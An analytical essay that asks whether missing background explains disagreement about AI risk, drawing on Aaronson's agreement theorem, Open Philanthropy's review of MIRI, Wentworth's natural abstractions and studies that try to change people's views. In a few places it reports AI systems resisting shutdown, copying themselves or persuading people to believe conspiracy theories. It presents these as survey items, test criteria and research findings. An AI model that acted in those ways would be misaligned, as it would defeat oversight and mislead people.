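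For example, a repair needs one part from each of two warehouses, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it can go ahead. Both know that each part is in stock half the time. Alice has looked in one warehouse and Bob in the other. Alice says the chance that the repair can go ahead is 50%. Bob can infer that she found her part, because otherwise she would have said 0%. If he has found his, he answers "100%" and she agrees, though neither has said what they saw.

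Such a conversation might take impossibly long if the two know a great deal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed in 2005 that it need not. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they will come to agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. Here ε is the largest difference between their estimates that still counts as agreement, and δ is the chance of failure that they are willing to accept, calculated from their common prior. To agree to within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%, they need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²), or 64, messages. The bound is the same whether they know ten facts or ten billion.

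The proof tracks the square of their estimates, averaged over all the ways the world might be. Until they agree in this sense, each message raises that average by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and they must agree within 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson also showed that they can replace the numbers with "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what a listener with no private information would think, if they send a constant factor more messages.

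If researchers and funders were like Alice and Bob, a funder would have no reason to ignore an opinion merely because its holder could not explain it. The researcher would have to listen just as carefully, since the funder's doubts may reflect something he doesn't know, such as how similar proposals have turned out. Real conversations between them depart from the theorem in several ways:

- **They probably don't share a prior.** A common prior would include the same probabilities for every reading of an ambiguous sentence and for every way of weighing evidence. Aaronson adds that people who blame different priors should ask where the difference came from, and why they trust their own.
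- **The funder doesn't know what the researcher could have seen.** Bob learned something from "50%" only because he knew what Alice would have said if her shelf had been empty. A funder who hears "90%" rarely knows what would have made the researcher say 40%.
- **The funder can't assume honesty.** An applicant for a grant gains if the funder comes to share his estimate.
- **Neither can do the calculations.** Aaronson's method for imitating ideal reasoners takes a number of steps that is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the modest agreement above, that expression is already 262,144.

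What people expect to happen when they disagree shows how far they are from this ideal. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of some event at 5% and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. If both were ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Few researchers expect a meeting to move a skeptical funder's estimate that far.

Two people can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Aaronson notes that if both ignored their evidence and said ½, they would agree immediately. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states Aumann's theorem for a prior that is both common and correct, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

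### Defer openly, or defer less

Alice's number was useful to Bob because it reflected what she herself had seen. When a researcher repeats someone else's estimate without saying so, the listener learns much less than they would assume. *The problem of graceful deference* is mainly about this. Benson-Tilsen argues that everyone has to defer on most questions because nobody can be an expert on everything. But he thinks hidden deference led people who worried about AI to make the same mistake, putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous systems. He proposes that people who must defer say so. Critics could then examine what Yudkowsky thinks instead of arguing against a supposed consensus.

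*Tools for deferring gracefully*, published the same month, suggests how to do this. People who adjust a probability because of others' opinions should also give the figure they had before. They should name the person they rely on and say what would make them stop, such as visible errors in that person's case or a history of plausible arguments that later proved wrong. For example, someone who can't argue about a virus's genetics can still say what would make him trust his chosen virologist less.

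Wei Dai objected that people should not have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy in the first place. He listed several judgements that had looked wrong, and that he had argued against, when Yudkowsky made them, including that a small team could win a race to build AI and also make it safe. Dai thought that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that becoming an expert on each question would take at least a career. He added that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, and that his example was meant to show how badly deference can go even when people choose the best available thinker.

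Dai then admitted partly misreading the post, but pointed out that it included the words "We don't have to stop deferring". Dai still wanted to know why so few people had noticed the mistakes, and suggested that Yudkowsky's confident style or a halo effect might have been the reason. Benson-Tilsen thought this was a good question but off topic.

Another reader worried that people who merely name their source would stop offering arguments others could test. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should give both the real cause of their belief and the best argument they know.

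The two pieces of advice suit different people. A funder can't follow Dai's advice on every proposal, but she can ask each reviewer to name anyone whose judgement he is relying on and to say what he thought before he heard it. If nine of twelve favourable reviewers name the same person, she has closer to four opinions than twelve. A researcher whose career rests on one strategic assumption has much more reason to examine it himself. Few will do so without support, so a funder could pay one or two people to spend a year on the assumption and publish what they find, including any disagreement with the person everyone else has been following.

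## Testing parts of the reasoning

An evaluator who can't follow a whole argument can often examine one piece of it closely. Few funders can pay someone to study one assumption for a year, but many doubts can be investigated with much less work. The table lists six ways to examine part of an argument, with rough guesses at the cost.

| Test | What sound reasoning should produce | What weak reasoning can fake | Cost |
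|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the smallest concrete example | A case simple enough to check by hand | A rehearsed case that leaves out the hard part | An hour |
| Ask what kind of thing the view predicts | A definite kind of observation, and one that would not fit | Facts that everyone already expected | An hour |
| Check one sub-claim in a field the evaluator knows | Work that holds up, or an error its author admits and repairs | Good work on a point the conclusion does not need | Days or weeks |
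| Restate the view and ask its holder for corrections | Corrections that become fewer and agree with each other | Approval of any friendly paraphrase | A few hours on each side |
| Ask which prerequisite an objection lacks | A named item that removes the objection once the objector learns it | A new missing item every time | An hour, plus the learning |
| Pay an outsider to study the view and report | Specific objections with specific answers | Praise from someone chosen for sympathy | Weeks or months |

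### Asking for a small example

John Wentworth, who made the predictions about bacteria, once claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents are. Soares reduced this to a case with two traders. A visitor offers a deal in which one trader loses $1 and the other gains $3. The market refuses because the losing trader won't agree. The visitor then offers the same deal with the roles reversed, and the other trader refuses. Accepting both deals would have left each trader $2 better off. Wentworth's point was that a market can pass up a certain gain even without circular preferences like Ana's.

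An outsider can follow Soares's objection in this form. Two capable traders would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract in advance. According to Soares, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, although Soares had tried several times to make the same objection abstractly without getting it across.

A proponent can prepare one good example but not every variation of it, so the evaluator should change a detail and ask what follows. Some sound claims have no small example. For instance, a single water molecule has no boiling point. In such cases, the proponent should be able to explain why size matters.

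### Asking what kind of thing the view predicts

It helps to ask what the view makes predictions about before asking for a prediction, as Ngo did. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, ran into this problem in 2016 while studying MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but nobody has worked out, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 5.

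Dewey asked what specific failure an advanced AI would show if, and only if, its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer but later called the attempt a mistake, because MIRI expected a better general theory of reasoning to help with many failures at once and mostly did not choose topics to prevent one particular failure.

That is a prediction about which research will prove useful, so the relevant evidence is the history of similar research. Dewey looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair a real one, and found none. Soares thought the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes was a better comparison. An outsider who knows some history of science can form an opinion on that comparison without understanding logical uncertainty.

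### Checking a familiar sub-claim

An evaluator can also look for a step that belongs to a field she knows, since she is more likely to notice a flaw there than in a step chosen at random. With either method, one good step is weak evidence about the others.

One MIRI paper was about online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and improves as results come in. Soares had written in advance that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result incorrect. A reviewer who knew the field then found several problems in the proofs, including one in the main ingredient of the central theorem, though he suspected that considerable effort would fix them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

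A funder can learn something from this about how carefully MIRI worked and how it responded to criticism, but very little about whether the theorem would make AI safer. Before checking a step, she should ask how much the conclusion would change if that step failed, and choose a different step if it would barely change.

### Restating the view, and naming what is missing

In the restatement test, the evaluator summarizes the view in half a page and asks its holder to correct the summary, as Shah did with Ngo and Yudkowsky. Including one deliberate mistake is useful, because a holder who approves the mistake is either not reading closely or has no definite view.

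Dewey wrote such a summary partway through his study of MIRI. It revealed many misunderstandings, including some where Dewey had understood a very different concept from the one Soares thought he had conveyed. Soares said afterwards that he should have asked Dewey to explain things back to him much more often.

When a proponent says an objection comes from missing background, the evaluator can ask what specifically is missing, learn it, and see whether the objection still holds. For example, the reviewer of the online learning paper asked why the paper had not used the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to predictors that have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper's third section describes a series of coin tosses that makes this method nearly certain when it shouldn't be. The reviewer could check this by running the method on that example.

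Soares answered differently when reviewers doubted that problems of self-reference in logic would matter to real AI systems. He wrote that choosing which problems to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions is very hard to pass on. That may well be true, but an objector can't learn anything from it. Soares hoped that a track record of success or failure in solving problems would eventually make the intuitions easier to judge.

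### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

These exchanges were part of a much larger review. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so in 2016 it examined five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. All five were in what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to work out in principle how an advanced system should reason and make decisions.

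Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. MIRI presented the fifth result, which was still confidential, to Dewey and Christiano in person. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

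Before the reviews, Soares had given his chances of a bad, middling or good verdict from the outside academics:

| Paper | Bad / middling / good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One was not extremely impressed, and another liked the general area more than the problem |
| Online learning | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found the gaps in the proofs, and another thought it added very little |
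| Optimal predictors (a draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Open Philanthropy called its reviews very mixed |
| Proof-producing reflection | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive work that few computer scientists could do |

Open Philanthropy judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems do come from deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy allowed that this might be because he understood them better.

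Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem, and how much time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also warned that it would probably stop renewing the grant in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

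MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers on inductive coherence and online learning were important steps, because together they had led to the confidential result, logical induction. The first paper gave a way to assign probabilities that are consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 100%. The second gave a way to assign probabilities that reflect patterns, so that a distant digit of π is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible, but logical induction did both. MIRI thought the reviewers might have missed the papers' importance because its explanations were weak, or because that importance was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

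One critic replied that poor research, or research on the wrong problem, explained the verdict better than inferential distance did. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, and the critic could hardly imagine a fairer evaluation. The critic said that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

Soares's forecasts help in weighing this dispute. He gave the inductive coherence paper an 80% chance of a less-than-good review. If weak papers get such reviews 95% of the time (an invented figure), a lukewarm review has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and lowers a 25% chance that the work is sound only to 22%. A good review would have a ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4. So if Soares was right about how outsiders react, their indifference was much weaker evidence than their enthusiasm would have been.

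Dewey's second restatement went better. In 2017 he summarised the case for MIRI's approach, starting from the premises that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. On this argument, without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. Soares called this a decent summary and reworded one premise to say that many mistakes that look small early in the design make a system extremely hard to align. Dewey still gave only a 10% chance that the research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He thought that teaching AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising. Since Soares more or less accepted Dewey's summary, misunderstanding of MIRI's basic case no longer explains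 most of their disagreement.

Later that year Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) gives two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so a large one no longer seemed as strong an endorsement. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now thought the case was much stronger that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

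How strongly one enthusiastic review supports a piece of work depends on how many people the funder asked. With the same invented rates of enthusiasm (20% for sound work and 5% for weak), the probability that exactly one of ten independent reviewers is enthusiastic is 27% if the work is sound and 32% if it is weak. The ratio is about 0.85, compared with 4 when the funder asks only one reviewer. However, the 2017 reviewer had read a better result than most of the earlier reviewers had, so simply pooling their verdicts would be unfair.

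The grants kept growing. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2.65 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy added $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI (2020) put the resulting support at $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its expected budget. Both grant pages describe much the same pros and cons as before and leave the amount to a committee's combined judgement. Neither cites a new technical review, so the larger sums are not evidence that the research had passed another test. The case for the research was still not easy to summarise, and *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) laid out several different arguments for it.

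### Natural abstractions

Outside researchers have also studied Wentworth's own research programme closely. He thinks that most complicated systems have small, useful summaries, and that many kinds of mind will learn much the same ones. For example, anyone can estimate the speed of a rotating gear from any small patch of it, whereas the exact motion of one atom can't be estimated from other parts of the gear. Wentworth proposed that these summaries, or natural abstractions, depend only on information stored redundantly in this way. If he is right, AI systems may share many human concepts, and researchers could look for those concepts inside them.

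In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of this work, after checking their understanding with Wentworth and showing him a draft. They split his view into nine claims, so that readers could accept some and doubt others. They also wrote full proofs of two theorems that had existed for about a year and a half only as sketches. Then they listed what was missing:

- **How a mind stores information.** An unbreakable code preserves all the information in a message, but nobody can use it. Two minds could hold the same information and still not share a concept in any useful sense.
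- **The choice of variables.** The positions of two particles may be redundant, while their midpoint and the distance between them, which describe the same system, are not.
- **Infinite limits.** The theorems describe what remains at unlimited distance, but a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away and not to anyone in another galaxy.
- **Evidence.** The theorems did not directly support several of the main claims, and there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

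Wentworth fully agreed about storage and infinite limits, and said he was working on both. He admitted that he had overstated what the theorems supported. He disagreed about variables, arguing that physical influences are local, which gives a preferred way to divide up the world. One reviewer replied that physicists use midpoints all the time.

They made less progress on why the work matters. The reviewers found it plausible that a theory of abstraction would help define an agent's values, but they were not sure it was necessary. Wentworth replied that this should not yet be clear to outsiders, who would first need to spend a lot of time failing at the underlying problems themselves. Like MIRI in 2016, he gave specific answers to technical objections but appealed to context the reviewers lacked when asked whether the research would be useful.

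Soares also studied the theory, having pursued a similar idea at MIRI. He questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours but could not make sense of much of the mathematics. He established, however, that one central theorem required infinitely many variables, and he asked how it could apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth conceded to the 2023 reviewers that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

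The theory has since become easier to check. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that the other's variables determine its own. Their answer uses two conditions, which the gear illustrates. A variable *mediates* between two patches if, once we know it, learning about one patch doesn't help us predict the other. It is *redundant* if we can work it out from either patch alone.

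Suppose one agent's variable mediates and the other's is redundant. Once we know the first agent's variable, the two patches are independent. The second agent's variable can be determined from either patch alone. Two independent things can't each determine the same quantity unless it is fixed, so the first agent's variable determines the second's.

Anyone who knows some probability can check this exact version of the argument. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a different proof, found by a reader. The argument does not show whether people and trained AI systems have variables that meet the conditions. It also assumes the division into patches, so it does not answer the reviewers' point about the choice of variables.

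In practice such conditions hold only approximately. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that bounds how fast the errors grow. About six weeks later two outsiders, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, showed that the theorem was wrong. Lorell (2025) acknowledged this in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* and gave a new proof, which uses a different measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Harwood later wrote in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that he and Gillen were still trying to prove a related claim, that whenever there is a natural latent involving chance, there is also one without chance that is almost as good.

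Stating the theorem exactly made this error easier to find, and the researchers deserve credit for correcting it promptly. But Gillen and Harwood were checking the mathematics, and even a correct theorem would not show how useful the programme is for alignment. The programme remains small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it.

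### What passing a test is worth

Suppose a funder has heard the appeal to missing context and puts the chance that a proposal is sound at 25%, as in the earlier example. She then applies a test that 70% of sound proposals pass and 14% of weak ones do. These figures are invented too. Out of 400 such proposals, 100 are sound and 300 are weak, so 70 sound ones and 42 weak ones pass. A proposal that passes therefore has a 70 in 112 chance of being sound, or about 63%. For one that fails, the chance drops to 30 in 288, or about 10%.

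The likelihood ratio here is 0.70/0.14, or 5, but it will fall if proposers know the test in advance. A language model can draft a small example, a list of prerequisites and a plausible prediction in minutes. If preparation raises the pass rate to 85% for sound proposals and 57% for weak ones, then 85 sound and 171 weak proposals pass, and passing raises the chance that a proposal is sound to only 33%. Preparation does help some researchers who have good ideas but explain them badly, because they will pass once they have practised. A funder can announce that she will ask for an example but wait until the meeting to choose how to vary it.

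Combining tests is risky for a similar reason, since a fluent speaker with a weak argument may do well on both. Passing a second, independent test with a ratio of 5 would raise the funder's estimate from 63% to 89%. But if 90% of the sound proposals that passed the first test also pass the second, and so do 70% of the weak ones, her estimate should rise only to 68%. She would learn more from a test that needs a different ability, such as having a specialist check a proof after the proposer has given a good example in conversation.

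## Whether shared background produces agreement

Dewey and Soares agreed on a summary of MIRI's case and still disagreed about its research, but they are only two people. If missing background explains much of the wider disagreement about alignment, teaching people the background should bring their views closer together. Several groups have tried this, with lessons lasting from a few minutes to a few months.

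### What teaching should change

Suppose alignment researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and outsiders put it at 5%. Suppose also that missing background accounts for half of this 20-point gap, and that a course teaches outsiders half of what they lack. The outsiders should then move by 20 × ½ × ½, or 5 points. In general,

shift = gap × *s* × *c*,

where *s* is the share of the gap that comes from missing background and *c* is the share of that background the course gets across. This treats learning as gradual. If the concepts form a long chain, views might not move at all until the last one is in place.

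If nobody changes their mind, *s* may be small, meaning that background was never the obstacle, or *c* may be small because the course taught too little. An experimenter can tell these apart only by testing what people have understood. A large shift is also ambiguous, because people also change their answers when a speaker is charming or when they can guess what the organisers hope to hear. Researchers, too, may need to change their views if they lack relevant background, such as how often confident forecasts of upheaval have failed.

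### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their knowledge of four alignment terms and four machine learning terms on a five-point scale. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this is a slip.)

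People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

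That may be true, but people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary. A job in AI safety could produce both the worry and the vocabulary. Field's percentages imply that only about eight respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship where Field did the work.

Those eight could account for nearly the whole correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged about 1.6 for agreement that the risks are overstated, and everyone else averaged about 3.3. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety researchers average 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averages 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group, and that familiarity is unrelated to concern within either group. Pooling the two groups still gives a correlation of about −0.2 between familiarity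 and agreement that the risks are overstated.

Knowing a term is also a poor measure of having the concept. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the name of the thesis that predicts this. The more concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so each camp could say the other lacks context.

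Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects.

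Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. The result counts against the hope that experts need only a good page or two, but it provides almost no evidence about an inferential distance that takes months to cover.

### Quick lessons for the public

Other short lessons have changed people's views, though not always because they learned something. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of the American public in which participants estimated the risk from AI, read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

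One of the eleven arguments was a control that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument for danger. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, but this result is a good reason not to treat a rating of "compelling" as a sign that someone has followed an argument. In a smaller round that presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

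At Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk, none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

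Newcomers and experts arrived with similar estimates, but the newcomers, who had the most to learn, moved the most and ended up more worried than people who had known the arguments for years. Inferential distance predicts the larger shift, but if knowing the arguments made people worry, the experts should have started out more worried than the newcomers. After about an hour, the newcomers' confidence had also risen more than anyone else's.

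The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. They suggest that the experts could better appreciate Kestin's objections, such as the point that training on human writing may help a model interpret human values. If so, some of the background that newcomers lacked makes people less worried.

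### The 2022 tournament and its results so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much more time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

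By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
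| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each row favours the specialists by a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would count much the same evidence four times, because all four reflect faster progress in language models.

The superforecasters may have done worse on AI partly because they knew less about it, as a defender of inferential distance could argue. But the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology, where progress was slower than expected. The specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect the technologies they study to advance quickly, which made their forecasts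 better for AI and worse for hydrogen.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that assumes nothing will change. The most accurate participants were about as worried about the long term as the least accurate. So the results give superforecasters a good reason to expect faster AI progress, but they don't show which group better estimated the risk of extinction.

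### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was probably not enough for even a smart person. The institute designed its next project partly to test this objection.

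*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in 2024, describes a project that, in April and May 2023, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The sceptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and questioned AI risk experts from places such as DeepMind. Sceptics and concerned participants also argued on a forum and met one to one every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

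| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Most of the change in estimates came from the concerned side, where six people lowered theirs and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, which was a new development rather than something they had learned from the sceptics. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

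Changes in very small probabilities look negligible in percentage points, so odds are a fairer measure. The concerned group's median began at odds of 1 to 3 and the sceptics' at 1 to 999, a factor of 333 apart. The sceptics' odds then grew by a factor of 1.2. They would need about 32 such increases to reach the concerned group's starting point, so on this scale *s* × *c* is about 1/32, or 3%. Even this small increase may be noise, since the sceptics' mean went down.

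The sceptics do seem to have learned the arguments. At the end, everyone listed the best three arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. Several sceptics named instrumental convergence as one of the concerned side's best points. This is weaker evidence than a restatement test, because the researchers themselves compared the lists instead of asking each side to correct the other's. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also thought the other side misunderstood them.

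But at least one sceptic, writing under the alias Gus, said he had followed the arguments about instrumental convergence and still believed that such thought experiments deserve "a high degree of skepticism".

### What the two groups disagreed about

The groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

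The organisers asked everyone to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A demonstration would worry the sceptics more than theory had, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the concerned group only from 22.7 to about 21.5 points.

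The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group's second most informative question was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, but the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from that. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected people they trust to change their minds only for a good reason. Each group evidently doubted that this was true of the other group's experts.

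Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. If these differences reflect basic commitments, the dispute comes close to what Fogelin called deep disagreement, and more shared background would not end it.

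One reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent counts against the prediction. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the disagreement about AI partly causes the difference in method. One could test this by asking the same people about an unrelated subject, to see whether those who trust long arguments about AI also trust them there.

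Another reader concluded, more harshly, that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to change the views of smart people with good forecasting records. As with the lukewarm reviews of MIRI's papers, how strongly this failure counts against an argument depends on how often sound but unfamiliar arguments change such people's views within eight weeks, which nobody has measured.

### Whether eighty hours was enough

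People who think the distance takes years to cover can say that the sceptics had barely begun. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. Eighty hours is 4% of a 2,000-hour working year. If covering the distance takes a year and learning is gradual, *c* was 4%. Since *s* × *c* was about 3%, missing background could account for three quarters of the gap, though it could also account for none of it. The project is therefore good evidence that a few weeks of serious discussion do not produce agreement, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a few years.

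But this reply must also apply to the newcomers at Harvard. If eighty hours with moderators and experts isn't enough to understand the case, then the newcomers hadn't understood it after an hour either, and their rising estimates are no evidence for it.

The reply would also make the hypothesis untestable if its defenders counted study as sufficient only once the student agreed. They can avoid this by saying in advance how much study is needed, what a student should be able to do halfway through, and roughly what most students will conclude. Dewey was still doubtful after spending about 100 hours on MIRI's research. A defender who thinks Dewey needed 1,000 hours should say so before the next person starts studying.

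Telling sceptics that they would agree if they studied more raises a further difficulty. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates he expects to hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 1 in 200 chance that study will bring him to 20%, because 1/200 of 20% is 0.1%. If he believed that study usually takes people to 20%, he should move most of the way there before studying. So a sceptic who stays at 0.1% doubts that study would bring him to agree, and the views of people who now know the subject well can't settle the question for him, because many of them chose the subject out of concern.

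A lottery would give better evidence. Suppose 200 sceptical volunteers apply for a paid year of study and a lottery admits 100 of them. If the researchers question all 200 a year later, including dropouts, any difference between the two groups would have to come from the year itself or from chance.

### Testing the idea with AI tutors

Paying 100 people for a year is expensive, but AI tutors could give long, individual lessons far more cheaply. Psychologists have already worked out much of the method by studying conversations in which an AI tries to change someone's mind about a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of the conversation. In one, the AI is told to inform people rather than persuade them, and in another it must persuade them without using evidence or rational argument. Some participants get a single message instead of a dialogue, and a control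 group chats with the AI about an irrelevant topic, such as cats and dogs.

An alignment experiment could use the same arrangement. If the tutor that only informs changed people's views about as much as the one that tries to persuade, that would support the idea that they had lacked information. If the tutor that offers no evidence did just as well, the background would explain little of the change.

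It would also need a tutor that argues the opposite case. In the studies behind *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. The AI could persuade people to believe such theories. (The researchers had it correct its false claims afterwards.) So if a tutor raises someone's estimate of AI risk, that doesn't show that what it taught is true.

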